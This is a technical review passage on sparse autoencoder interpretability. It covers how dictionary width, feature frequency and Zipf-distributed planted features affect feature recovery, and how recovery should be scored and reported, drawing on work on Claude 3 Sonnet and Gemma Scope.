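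2. Solving for n_i gives n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1 + b)). In terms of rank, this is n_i ∝ i^(−g), with g = (1 + a)/(1 + b).
3. Let D be the number of features that the SAE discovers, meaning that they receive at least one latent. The last of them receives about one, so n_i ≈ (D/i)^g.
4. The allocations must add up to the width, so L ≈ D^g · (1 + 2^(−g) + … + D^(−g)).

The result depends on whether g is above or below 1. If b is larger than a, g is below 1 and the sum in step 4 grows roughly as D^(1 − g)/(1 − g). The number of discovered features is then D ≈ L · (b − a)/(1 + b), a constant share of the width. If b is smaller than a, g is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant as D grows. D then grows only as L^((1 + b)/(1 + a)), and a shrinking share of the latents goes to new features. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, for example, an SAE with ten times as many latents discovers five times as many features.

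A single manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated an optimal allocation in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed just one latent. With a = 0.5 and a much smaller b, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

It is unclear whether such manifolds exist in language models. The value of 0.05 for b comes from SAEs trained on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, where all points are equally far from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues varied the distance between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider this case more realistic because features in real models also vary in strength. They also looked for crowded decoder directions in SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma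 2 models. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents that pointed almost exactly the same way as another latent. In the one SAE they examined closely, the neighbours of these latents were all dead. This looks more like an accident of training than latents sharing a manifold.

Planted features from the standard generator should not absorb extra latents. Each feature has a single direction and varies only in magnitude, so one latent can reproduce it fully and a second would add nothing. In the model, ℓ drops at the first latent and then stays flat, which corresponds to an infinitely large b. Every latent then goes to a new feature, and D equals L. If an SAE does give several latents to one planted feature, something else must be the cause, such as a hierarchy, correlations between features or the training. Testing the manifold explanation requires a generator that plants manifolds.

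The frequency assumption does not match most synthetic data either. The model's a is the Zipf exponent minus one, so a positive a means an exponent above 1. Synthetic data usually has exponents of 0.5 to 1, which correspond to values of a between −0.5 and 0. The rank cut-off still holds for these values, since it only requires that the features have an order. But the prediction that the loss falls as L^(−a) fails, because with a negative a the formula rises with width. Instead, with N planted features and an exponent s below 1, an SAE misses a share of firings equal to roughly 1 − (L/N)^(1 − s). This share depends on the fraction of features the dictionary covers and reaches zero when L equals N.

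Even if the planted features were manifolds, these exponents would formally keep the SAE in the favourable regime, because a is negative and therefore smaller than b, but the SAE could still use its latents inefficiently. With 4,096 latents and b = 0.05, the formula in step 4 gives about 2,200 discovered features at an exponent of 0.5 but only about 700 at an exponent of 1. These figures are rough because the model leaves out constants, but they show that manifolds could crowd out rare features well before the exponent passes 1.

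For real models, Michaud and colleagues estimated a from the firing frequencies of latents. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, the frequencies fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 between ranks 100 and 10,000, which they read as an a of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition the slope is −(1 + a), which makes a −0.26 and −0.43. Another estimate, based on how the performance of language models improves with size, puts a between 0.07 and 0.34, but they call it highly speculative. Latent frequencies are also an uncertain guide to feature frequencies, so it is unclear whether a is positive or negative. If it is negative, the regime in which manifolds absorb nearly all new latents cannot occur.

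### Concept frequency and dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known evidence for a frequency cut-off in a real model comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2024). They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They then tested whether these SAEs had latents for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category.

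For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt that named it and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each latent responded to, and a human judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. To estimate how common the concepts were, they searched for each name in a sample of text similar to the SAEs' training data.

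Concepts that occurred often almost always had a latent, and very rare ones usually had none. In each SAE, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which are those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The table shows what this means for the three SAEs. The numbers of live latents in its first two rows are calculated from the published shares of dead ones.

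| Latents | Share dead | Live latents | A concept is more likely than not to have a latent if it occurs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | slightly less than once per 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | slightly less than once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | slightly less than once per 12 million tokens |

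When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. Each rose gradually from rare to common concepts, as expected near the cut-off. They concluded that finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents.

The threshold also suggests an exponent close to 1. If firing probabilities fall as i^(−s) and the SAE keeps the L most common features, the rarest one it keeps has a probability proportional to L^(−s). Between the smallest and the largest SAE, the number of live latents grew about twelvefold, and the threshold frequency fell by about the same factor. With an exponent of 0.5, it would have fallen by a factor of only about 3.5.

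This estimate relies on several assumptions. A latent for a city may also fire on descriptions that never name it, so the frequency of the name understates how often the latent fires. The model's own training data closely resembled the SAEs', so rare concepts were rare there too. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had failed to find a feature or the model had never formed a clear one. The model could list all the London boroughs, but they found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest SAE. However, a model can also represent a borough through a combination of broader features rather than a dedicated one.

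The effects of width and training data are also hard to separate. Templeton and colleagues suggest that an SAE might need a fixed number of examples to learn a feature. If so, a dictionary twice as wide needs about twice as much data to reach features half as common. A feature could therefore lack a latent because the dictionary is too narrow or because the SAE saw too few examples of it. Synthetic data avoid these difficulties because the experimenter knows that every feature is present in the activations and can change the width without changing the number of samples.

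Nobody seems to have repeated this analysis directly on a newer model, but later work is relevant to parts of it. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models. Of the directions learned by the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent in one model and 69 per cent in the other had a close match in every larger SAE. Latents that fired more often were more likely to have these matches. The larger SAEs had a similar number of broad latents and a longer tail of specific ones. These results support the idea that SAEs add features roughly in order of frequency, but the study compared SAEs only with each other, not with an independent list of concepts.

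*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes one case from image models, in which the SAE did not learn a latent for birds with purple underparts because they were so rare in a collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes. The paper attributes this to too little training signal, so the example again does not show whether more latents would have helped.

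Other findings suggest that extra latents don't always represent the next rarest concepts, or even new and useful features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that larger SAEs may also learn narrow combinations of concepts that smaller SAEs already represent separately. Representing a frequent combination with one active latent instead of two improves sparsity. Vafaii and colleagues increased the width of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents. The standard designs they tested largely stopped improving at detecting known concepts, while their own method, which has no encoder, continued to improve.

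### Narrow and full-width tests

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for their 16,384 planted features. They argue that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features, so a realistic test should too. At this width, around nine active features per sample have no latent, and their directions overlap slightly with those of the features that have one. The SAE has to learn its latents despite this interference. A full-width SAE that has learned every feature no longer faces it, so a full-width test could favour a method that fails when some features have no latent.

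A narrow test cannot show whether a method can learn rare features. At the recommended width, at least 12,288 planted features cannot have their own latent, however well the SAE is trained, even though the data contains enough examples of them (see the counts above). The benchmark's direction match does not penalize an SAE for missing them. It averages over as many pairs as there are latents, so an SAE that perfectly recovers 4,096 features and misses all the others gets the maximum score. Among the features an SAE can recover, a narrow test still shows whether it prefers common features to rare ones and how much it mixes them.

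Full-width tests give the SAE one latent per planted feature, so a missing feature can't be blamed on the width. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 100 latents for 100 planted features that all fire equally often. Korznikov and colleagues use 3,200 latents for 3,200 features. In their test, three SAE designs explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the planted features, so having enough latents does not ensure recovery.

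This design requires the experimenter to know the number of features, which is impossible with a real model. It also has no spare latents, so every dead or duplicated latent leaves at least one feature without its own. Some features may be missing only for this reason. Training the same SAE with twice as many latents as features helps to check this. If the missing features then appear, the SAE was short of usable latents; otherwise, the problem is more likely to be the training method or the number of examples.

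It makes sense to run both designs on the same data, with widths in between. For 16,384 planted features, widths of 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 latents would be enough to separate the main explanations. In the ideal case, the rarest quarter of the features should be absent at the first two widths and present at the other two. A common feature that is missing at 4,096 latents points to a training problem even in the narrow test, because it ranks well above the cut-off. Peng and colleagues summarise such results in one number. They find the largest n for which the SAE has recovered at least 90 per cent of the n most common features, and divide n by the width. For widths up to the number of planted features, a value near 1 means that the SAE has reached the cut-off.

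Comparisons across widths need a baseline, because a larger dictionary offers more chances for an accidental match. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* reports that even an untrained SAE matched labelled concepts better as its width rose from 128 to 4,096 latents. Scoring an untrained SAE at each width shows how much of an apparent gain comes from chance. The activation limit also has to grow with the width. In the benchmark, it rises from about 25 at 4,096 latents to about 34 at full width.

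## Scoring recovery separately for common and rare features

An SAE latent can point almost exactly along a rare feature and still detect it poorly, because the latent also fires on many samples that don't contain the feature. Researchers therefore score directions and firings separately. Both scores depend on how often the feature occurs, and an average over the whole dictionary can hide failure on rare features.

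### Matching directions

The usual score for directions is the direction match. It starts with the cosine similarity between every decoder direction w_j and every planted direction d_i. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, and the score is the mean over the matched pairs:

direction match = (1 / min(L, N)) · Σ |w_j · d_i|

Here L is the dictionary width and N is the number of planted features. The formula does not include p_i, so a feature that fires once in 2,000 samples carries as much weight as one that fires in half of them. The direction match is therefore useful for studying the tail if the dictionary is wide enough to cover it.

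However, random latents score above zero on this measure, because a random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the nearest planted feature. This is about the same as the similarity between each of the benchmark's own features and its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso derive this value from the exact distribution of random cosines. Their shortcut formula, √(ln N / D), gives 0.11, which is about a quarter too low. A full-width SAE that learned three quarters of the features perfectly and left its other latents at random would score about 0.78 rather than 0.75.

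To compute uniqueness, each latent is matched to the planted feature it resembles most, and the number of distinct features matched is divided by L, the number of latents. Several latents on one common feature lower the score, but latents that have learned nothing can still score high because their matches are spread over many features by chance. A random decoder with 4,096 latents would score about 0.88 against 16,384 features, and one with 16,384 latents about 0.63. High uniqueness therefore rules out heavy duplication but doesn't show that the SAE has learned any rare features.

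### Base rates and false firings

To score a latent as a detector, we compare the samples in which it fires with those in which its feature is active. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that are correct, recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature is active in a share p of samples, and a latent fires on all of those and on a share q of the rest. Its recall is 1 and its precision is p / (p + q(1 − p)). The table shows the result for a false-positive rate q of 0.1 per cent. The last column gives the F1 of a useless latent that fires on every sample.

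| Firing probability p | True firings per million samples | False firings per million samples | Precision | F1 | F1 of an always-on latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 900 | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 990 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 999 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| 0.0005 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

The detector makes errors at the same rate in every row, but its F1 in the last row is half that in the first. An SAE can therefore have a lower F1 on rare features even if it learned them as accurately as common ones. The lower F1 does mean that the latent is less useful in practice, because two of every three firings in the last row are wrong.

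Accuracy hides the problem, because a latent that never fires is correct on 99.95 per cent of samples for a feature with p = 0.0005. Tests with equal numbers of positive and negative examples hide it too, because they raise the base rate to one half. The detector in the table would then score 99.95 per cent for every feature.

Interference makes low false-positive rates hard to reach. Activation vectors in the benchmark have an average length of 28, so the other active features add noise with a standard deviation of about 28/√768, or 1.0, along any direction. Consider a latent that projects the vector onto its feature's direction and fires above a threshold. At p = 0.0005, a precision of 0.9 allows at most one false firing in about 18,000 samples, which requires a threshold near 4. The rarest features have a mean magnitude of 4.0, so the latent would miss about half of their firings. At p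 = 0.1, a threshold of about 2.3 gives the same precision, and the latent would miss very few firings. These figures assume the interference is normally distributed, but they show why avoiding false firings on a rare feature can mean missing many real ones, even when the latent's direction is exactly right.

### Activation strengths and the two meanings of "MCC"

Precision and recall ignore how strongly a latent fires. The coefficient correlation takes strength into account. For each matched pair it is the Pearson correlation, over all evaluation samples, between the planted magnitude c_i and the latent's activation f_j:

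r_ij = cov(c_i, f_j) / (sd(c_i) · sd(f_j))

The overall score is the mean correlation over pairs of features and latents. Multiplying all of a latent's activations by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so the score doesn't measure uniform shrinkage. Samples in which neither the feature nor the latent is active contribute little, so the correlation for a rare feature depends on a small number of firings.

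Correlation also penalizes weak false firings less than F1 does. If the latent in the last row of the table always fired with the same strength as its feature, the correlation would be 0.58. If its false firings were only a tenth as strong, the correlation would rise to 0.99, but F1 would stay at 0.50 because the benchmark counts any activation above zero as a firing. When the two scores differ this much, raising the threshold may be enough to fix the detector.

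Papers use the abbreviation MCC for both the direction match and the coefficient correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use it for "mean correlation coefficient", which is the direction match, and Vafaii and colleagues follow them. Choi and colleagues use it for "mean coefficient correlation" and call the direction match DCS, short for decoder cosine similarity. Elsewhere in machine learning, MCC usually stands for the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between two on/off variables.

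The confusion matters most when training fails. In one failed run by Choi and colleagues, a TopK SAE on 12,288 equally common features had a direction match of 0.18 and a coefficient correlation of 0.02. Both scores are close to chance, but the chance level is zero only for the correlation, so the direction match looks like partial recovery. The scores also differ when training goes well. A ReLU SAE on 3,072 equally common features reached a direction match of 0.98 but a coefficient correlation of only 0.83. When Choi and colleagues kept its decoder and optimised the activations separately for each sample, the correlation rose to 0.975, so most of the shortfall came from the encoder.

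Explained variance needs no matching. It compares the reconstruction error with the variance of the activation vectors:

R² = 1 − E‖a − â‖² / Var(a)

A reconstruction score of 1 is perfect, and always predicting the mean vector scores 0. Some of the ReLU SAEs that Choi and colleagues trained at a Zipf exponent of 1 scored below 0. The score can stay high even when an SAE misses most rare features, because those features contribute little variance, as shown above for narrow dictionaries.

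### Averaging over latents or over planted features

When a test has thousands of features, researchers report averages. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with the planted feature it resembles most, then average precision, recall and F1 over latents. Several latents can be paired with the same feature, and a feature that isn't the closest match for any latent is left out of the average.

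For example, suppose ten planted features fire with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.133 and so on down to 0.04, following Zipf's law with exponent 1. Two SAEs have eight latents each. SAE A has two latents for each of the four most common features, and every latent detects its feature perfectly. SAE B has one latent for each of the eight most common features, and every latent detects its feature imperfectly.

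| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a latent | 1 to 4 | 1 to 8 |
| F1 of each latent | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean F1 over latents | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mean F1 over planted features | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Mean F1 over planted features, weighted by frequency | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Mean F1 over the five rarest features | 0 | 0.48 |

SAE A scores higher when we average over latents, although it misses six of the ten features. Adding a thousand features that neither SAE detects would not change these averages. SAE B scores much higher when we average over planted features and give each missed feature an F1 of zero. Weighting by frequency, Σ p_i · F1_i / Σ p_i, almost removes the difference, because the four features that SAE A detects account for 71 per cent of all firings.

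The averages are all valid, but they measure different things. The mean over latents estimates how far we can trust a latent picked at random, and the frequency-weighted mean roughly describes how well the SAE accounts for the features in a typical sample. Only the unweighted mean over planted features measures how much of the planted dictionary the SAE has found. An SAE that perfectly detected the benchmark's 4,096 most common features and no others would score 1.00 averaged over latents, about 0.73 weighted by frequency and 0.25 averaged over planted features.

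### Rare F1 and the probe ceiling

Vafaii and colleagues report a separate score for rare features, called Rare F1. It is the mean F1 over the rarest 25 per cent of planted features (4,096 of 16,384 in the benchmark). They compute it on a million held-out samples for SAEs with as many latents as planted features. The SAEs need this full width because a narrower SAE's score would mostly reflect its width.

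Rare F1 needs a one-to-one matching between features and latents, like the one used for the direction match. Without it, one broad latent could count as the detector for several rare siblings. A feature whose matched latent is dead or unrelated should stay in the average, with an F1 at or near zero.

Which features fall in the rarest quarter also depends on whether the experimenter ranks them by specified or measured rates. By the specified rates, the benchmark's rarest quarter contains only features outside the hierarchy. By the rates calculated earlier, more than half of the features in that quarter are at the bottom of a tree, so a low Rare F1 could be due to the hierarchy as much as to rarity.

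A score for rare features also needs a ceiling for comparison. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated one by training logistic-regression probes, linear detectors that learn from the correct labels. They trained one probe per feature on vectors from a pool of two million activations, held back a fifth of the pool for testing, and chose each probe's threshold to maximise F1 on validation data. The probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97, while the best SAE reached about 0.88.

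This ceiling covers only the first 4,096 features, which have the highest specified frequencies. A linear detector can pick out these common features almost perfectly despite the interference, but the ceiling for the other 12,288 is unknown. The base-rate arithmetic suggests that it is lower, and the rarer features also have fewer positive examples. At p = 0.0005, a pool of two million vectors contains about 1,000 firings, with about 200 of them in the test set. An SAE with a Rare F1 of 0.7 might be close to the limit or far from it. Training probes on the rare features, preferably with a larger pool, would show which.

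The comparison with SAEs is not entirely fair even for common features, because each probe has a threshold tuned for F1, whereas an SAE latent counts as firing at any value above zero. Tuning a threshold for each latent on separate data would show how much of the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 comes from weak false firings.

### Checking proxy scores against planted features

Planted features also let researchers check whether the proxy scores used for real models track recovery. SAEBench is a widely used set of tests that produce such scores for SAEs trained on language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents on the synthetic benchmark, using five designs at seven L0 levels. He built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests and compared their rankings of the SAEs with the rankings by direction match and F1.

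The first test, sparse probing, trains a classifier on the k latents most informative about a concept. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to the classifier for one class and checks whether its performance drops more than that of the classifiers for related classes. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data in which two attributes always occur together, removes the latents tied to the unwanted attribute, and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears. The table gives each test's rank correlation with the direction match for features among the 4,096 most common, where 1 means identical rankings.

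| Proxy score | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4 and 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 and 500 latents removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 and 500 latents removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked the direction match reasonably well, but it saturated. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on single common features, although their direction matches ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP was unrelated to the direction match at its standard setting of ten latents, and it tended to give lower scores to SAEs with higher F1. SCR did well overall at ten latents, but it ranked an artificial SAE with perfect directions and activations below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends against using TPP and SCR.

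The study also shows that the SAE with the best direction match may not have the best F1. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, F1 fell steadily in four of the five designs, while the direction match levelled off or rose slightly. Additional activations produce false firings, which lower precision but don't necessarily change a latent's direction. Choosing L0 by direction match alone could therefore give latents that detect features poorly.

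The results provide little evidence about rare features, even for sparse probing. The classifiers used balanced classes, which removes the base-rate effect. All tasks also drew on a pool of 60,000 activation vectors, in which a feature with p = 0.0005 fires about 30 times. For SCR, Chanin required at least 100 samples with both attributes present. Two independent features that each fire in 4 per cent of samples are expected to fire together 96 times, just below this minimum. He tried to build SCR tasks from features beyond the first 4,096, but they fired together too rarely.

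The proxies also behaved differently when the firing rates changed. Sparse probing on features beyond the first 4,096 served as a negative control, since an SAE of this width should have no latents for them. The control's correlation with the direction match was 0.23 in the standard data, 0.13 when all firing probabilities were halved and 0.73 when they were 1.5 times as high. Each altered version involved only nine SAEs, four of them artificial, so the exact values are uncertain. But the results suggest that a proxy validated at one set of frequencies needs to be checked again at another.

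### A reporting procedure

The following steps keep common and rare features apart at little extra cost.

1. **Group the features by measured frequency.** Bands such as above 1 per cent, 0.1 to 1 per cent and below 0.1 per cent are easier to compare across generators than quarters, because the rarest quarter of one data set may be more common than the median feature of another. State how many features each band contains and what share of all firings they account for.
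2. **Match once, over the whole dictionary.** Split the matched pairs into bands afterwards. Matching within each band separately would let the same latent count as the partner of a common feature and of a rare one. Matching by direction is safer here than matching by activation, which would depend on very few firings for the rarest features.
3. **Report several scores per band.** Give the direction match, precision, recall and F1, averaged over planted features, and count features without a partner as zero in the last three. Low precision points to false firings and low recall to missed ones. Explained variance applies only to the SAE as a whole.
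4. **State the chance level.** For the direction match, score a random decoder of the same width in the same way. Among all pairs of 16,384 random latents and 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the highest cosine similarity would be about 0.21, so a clearly higher value is unlikely to be an accident. It may still mean weak recovery, since a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.3 can reproduce only 9 per cent of the feature's squared magnitude. For F1, the chance level of an always-on latent is 2p / (1 + p), which reaches 0.57 for a feature that fires in 40 per cent of samples.
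5. **Choose the evaluation sample for the rarest band.** The standard error of recall is √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the true recall and n the number of times the feature fires. For a recall of 0.8, it is 0.057 with 50 firings and 0.018 with 500, so the 95 per cent margins are about 11 and 3.5 percentage points. At p = 0.0005, these counts require 100,000 and one million samples.

Fifty firings per feature are enough to estimate the average for a large band, because the errors of thousands of features largely cancel out, but too few to tell which individual features an SAE has missed. Larger samples are quick to generate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that their software produces about 300,000 samples per second on one GPU, so ten million take just over half a minute. A larger evaluation sample doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, so the comparison also needs several SAEs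 trained from different random seeds.

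## What happens to recovery as the tail gets heavier

The most direct evidence on how heavier tails affect recovery comes from Choi and colleagues, who trained six existing SAE designs on each of the 16 settings described earlier. Heavier tails lowered recovery when there were few planted features, but when there were many, four of the six designs recovered more of them when they occurred at unequal rates than at equal ones. These results only partly support the expectation that SAEs recover fewer planted features as the Zipf exponent rises, which assumes that rare features are harder to learn.

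### Results across exponents and feature counts

Every SAE in this experiment had one latent per planted feature, so any missing features were not due to a shortage of latents. For each setting, Choi and colleagues trained three SAEs of each design from different random seeds on the same pool of one million samples. The direction match had a standard deviation of at most 0.01 across seeds. That figure reflects variation in training, but new planted directions might shift the results somewhat.

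The table gives the direction match for the TopK SAE, the ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, and the Matching Pursuit SAE (MP-SAE). MP-SAE chooses latents one at a time, always taking the one that best fits the part of the vector still unexplained. The average number of active latents is in brackets. A direction match of about 0.15 is no better than chance, since two failed SAEs from different seeds match each other about that well.

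| Design | Planted features | Exponent 0 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 (60) | 0.94 (90) | 0.89 (90) | 0.75 (60) |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 (60) | 0.80 (90) | 0.70 (90) | 0.55 (60) |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 (60) | 0.46 (60) | 0.51 (90) | 0.45 (60) |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 (60) | 0.30 (60) | 0.35 (60) | 0.36 (60) |
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 (67) | 0.97 (113) | 0.70 (120) | 0.33 (102) |
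| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 (76) | 0.90 (116) | 0.37 (73) | 0.16 (56) |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 (63) | 0.51 (76) | 0.36 (109) | 0.18 (126) |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 (87) | 0.44 (102) | 0.27 (100) | 0.17 (109) |
| MP-SAE | 3,072 | 0.99 (58) | 0.93 (59) | 0.25 (60) | 0.20 (60) |
| MP-SAE | 6,144 | 0.99 (58) | 0.94 (59) | 0.25 (60) | 0.19 (60) |
| MP-SAE | 9,216 | 0.17 (60) | 0.18 (60) | 0.20 (60) | 0.19 (60) |
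| MP-SAE | 12,288 | 0.18 (60) | 0.32 (60) | 0.18 (60) | 0.19 (60) |

With the ReLU SAE, recovery falls sharply as the dictionary grows and the tail gets heavier, as Choi and colleagues say in their summary, apart from a small rise at 12,288 features between exponents 0 and 0.5. Their summary doesn't fit TopK, whose recovery between exponents 0 and 1 falls by 0.23 with 3,072 features but rises by 0.22 with 9,216.

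The other three designs behave more like TopK than like the ReLU SAE. BatchTopK scores the same as TopK or slightly lower in every setting. Matryoshka SAEs start lower, at 0.82 with 3,072 equally common features, and fall only to 0.70 at an exponent of 1. With 9,216 or 12,288 features, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and a recent variant called iSAE all have a direction match 0.10 to 0.22 higher at an exponent of 1 than when all features are equally common.

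### The effect of size at equal rates

At exponent 0, all features are equally common, so a heavy tail can't explain any decline in that column. TopK falls from 0.98 to 0.18 as the number of features quadruples. The ReLU SAE is still at 0.97 with 6,144 features, then drops to 0.37. MP-SAEs fall from near-perfect recovery at 6,144 features to chance at 9,216.

Adding features also makes each one rarer, which could explain the drop. With 9,216 equally common features, each one fires about 6,510 times in the pool. With 3,072 features and an exponent of 1, only the 1,070 most common features (35 per cent) fire that often. If TopK learned all of those perfectly and the rest stayed at chance, its direction match would be about 0.45, but the actual value is 0.75. TopK therefore learned many features that fire less often than the ones it failed to learn in the larger dictionary.

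Scarcity alone can't explain TopK's collapse. Adding features also crowds more directions into the same 768 dimensions, and this crowding is the obvious other candidate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested it more directly on their benchmark by keeping the 16,384 features and their firing probabilities and varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. As the directions became more crowded, explained variance fell for every design except the MP-SAE. For MP-SAEs it rose, while their direction match and F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that MP-SAEs exploit the overlap between features to reconstruct vectors without learning the features themselves.

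The same thing seems to happen in the equal-rate results of Choi and colleagues. The explained variance of MP-SAEs rises from 0.47 at 9,216 features to 0.57 at 12,288, although their direction match is at chance in both cases.

The ReLU SAE is less sensitive than TopK to crowding but more sensitive to unequal frequencies. It scores 0.78 on 9,216 equally common features but only 0.33 on 3,072 features with an exponent of 1. Claims about how SAEs respond to heavy tails therefore need to specify the design.

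### Why a heavier tail can raise the average

A heavier tail helps TopK when there are 9,216 or more features, even though it makes most features rarer. A plausible explanation is that TopK fails on all features alike when they are equally common, whereas unequal rates make some of them common enough to learn.

The averages give a rough estimate of how many features are learned if each planted feature is assumed to be either learned about as well as in the easiest setting, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, or missed, with a similarity of 0.15. TopK's scores with 9,216 features then correspond to about 9 per cent of features learned at equal rates, 38 per cent at an exponent of 0.5, 44 per cent at 0.7 and 36 per cent at 1. The same calculation with the coefficient correlation gives 6, 27, 31 and 27 per cent. The true shares are uncertain because many features may be partly learned, but both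 scores suggest a large gain from unequal rates.

Frequency doesn't fully explain this gain. At an exponent of 0.5, about 2,340 of the 9,216 features, or a quarter, fire more often than they would at equal rates. The two estimates put the number of learned features between 2,500 and 3,500, so some of the learned features are probably no more common than those that TopK missed at equal rates.

One possible reason is that the most common quarter of features accounts for half of all firings. Once the SAE has learned these features, it can subtract them, which leaves half as much interference when it learns the rest. When all features fire at equal rates, no group is easy enough to learn first. Recording which features the SAE learns at each stage of training would test this.

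Choi and colleagues report only averages over all planted features, so we can't tell which features the SAEs recovered. TopK probably learns the common ones and misses the rare ones, but this is an inference. Splitting the matched pairs by frequency, as described in the previous section, would show whether it is true without any new training.

### Failures that affect common features too

The inference works less well at an exponent of 1. With 3,072 features, TopK's direction match of 0.75 corresponds to learning about 73 per cent of the features. If these were the most common ones and the SAE reproduced them perfectly, it would explain about 94 per cent of the variance, because the rarest 27 per cent contribute so little. It explains only 52 per cent, so a large part of the error must come from features that are not rare.

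BatchTopK shows the same problem more clearly. In this setting its direction match is 0.74, almost the same as TopK's, but it explains only 13 per cent of the variance, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across seeds. The two scores can differ widely because the few most common features dominate the squared error but have little effect on the direction match, which is averaged over 3,072 directions.

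The ReLU SAE fails more completely. At an exponent of 1, its explained variance ranges from −0.07 to −0.38 across the four feature counts, although the decoder offset alone could reach 0. With 6,144 features or more, the ReLU SAEs fail to learn the data at all, including the common features. Their explained variance is close to the −0.3 or so that an SAE returning only zeros would score with the published settings, even though they have 56 to 126 active latents per sample. Their direction match of 0.16 to 0.18 is also close to chance.

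The six features that are always on at an exponent of 1 may contribute to these failures, because they and other very common features give the activation vectors a large constant part. With 3,072 planted features, the average vector accounts for about 2 per cent of the mean squared length when all features fire at equal rates, 4 per cent at an exponent of 0.5, 11 per cent at 0.7 and 26 per cent at 1. The decoder offset should absorb this constant part, but an SAE may instead use latents to represent it or mix it into many decoder directions.

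The MP-SAE results are consistent with this. With 3,072 and 6,144 features, the direction match collapses between exponents of 0.5 and 0.7, the same range in which the first always-on features appear. The MP-SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe has no decoder offset, so if Choi and colleagues used the same version, its latents had to represent the constant part.

With 3,072 features and an exponent of 0.7, about 720 of the MP-SAE latents are also near-duplicates of other latents. SAEs trained from different seeds match each other at 0.60 but match the planted features at only 0.25. They seem to have learned real structure in the data other than the planted features, and the average vector is a good candidate.

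This case also shows that agreement between seeds can be a misleading sign of success. Choi and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.90) between this agreement and the recovery of planted directions across all their synthetic settings. The MP-SAEs at high exponents are a clear exception, and a real model has no planted features that researchers could use to detect such an exception.

Flattening the top of the frequency curve would separate the two problems. If the failures at an exponent of 1 disappear when no feature fires in more than, say, 40 per cent of samples, the rare tail did not cause them.

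### Could the activation limit or too few examples explain the decline?

A TopK SAE activates about ten latents too many at an exponent of 1, but this probably explains little of the decline. With 3,072 or 6,144 features and an exponent of 0.5, the best results came from a limit of 90 active latents, 30 more than the 60 active features in the data. Ten surplus latents are therefore unlikely to reduce TopK's direction match by a quarter. This isn't conclusive, because the best limit may depend on the exponent.

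The ReLU SAE has no fixed limit on the number of active latents. Choi and colleagues chose its L1 coefficient separately for each setting to keep that number comparable, but it still ranged from 56 to 126. Some of the differences between neighbouring cells in the table may therefore come from the choice of coefficient. With 9,216 features, however, they used the same coefficient at exponents of 0, 0.5 and 0.7. The direction match fell from 0.78 to 0.51 and then to 0.36, while the number of active latents rose from 63 to 109. The feature strengths also stayed the same, so the change in frequencies must have caused both effects.

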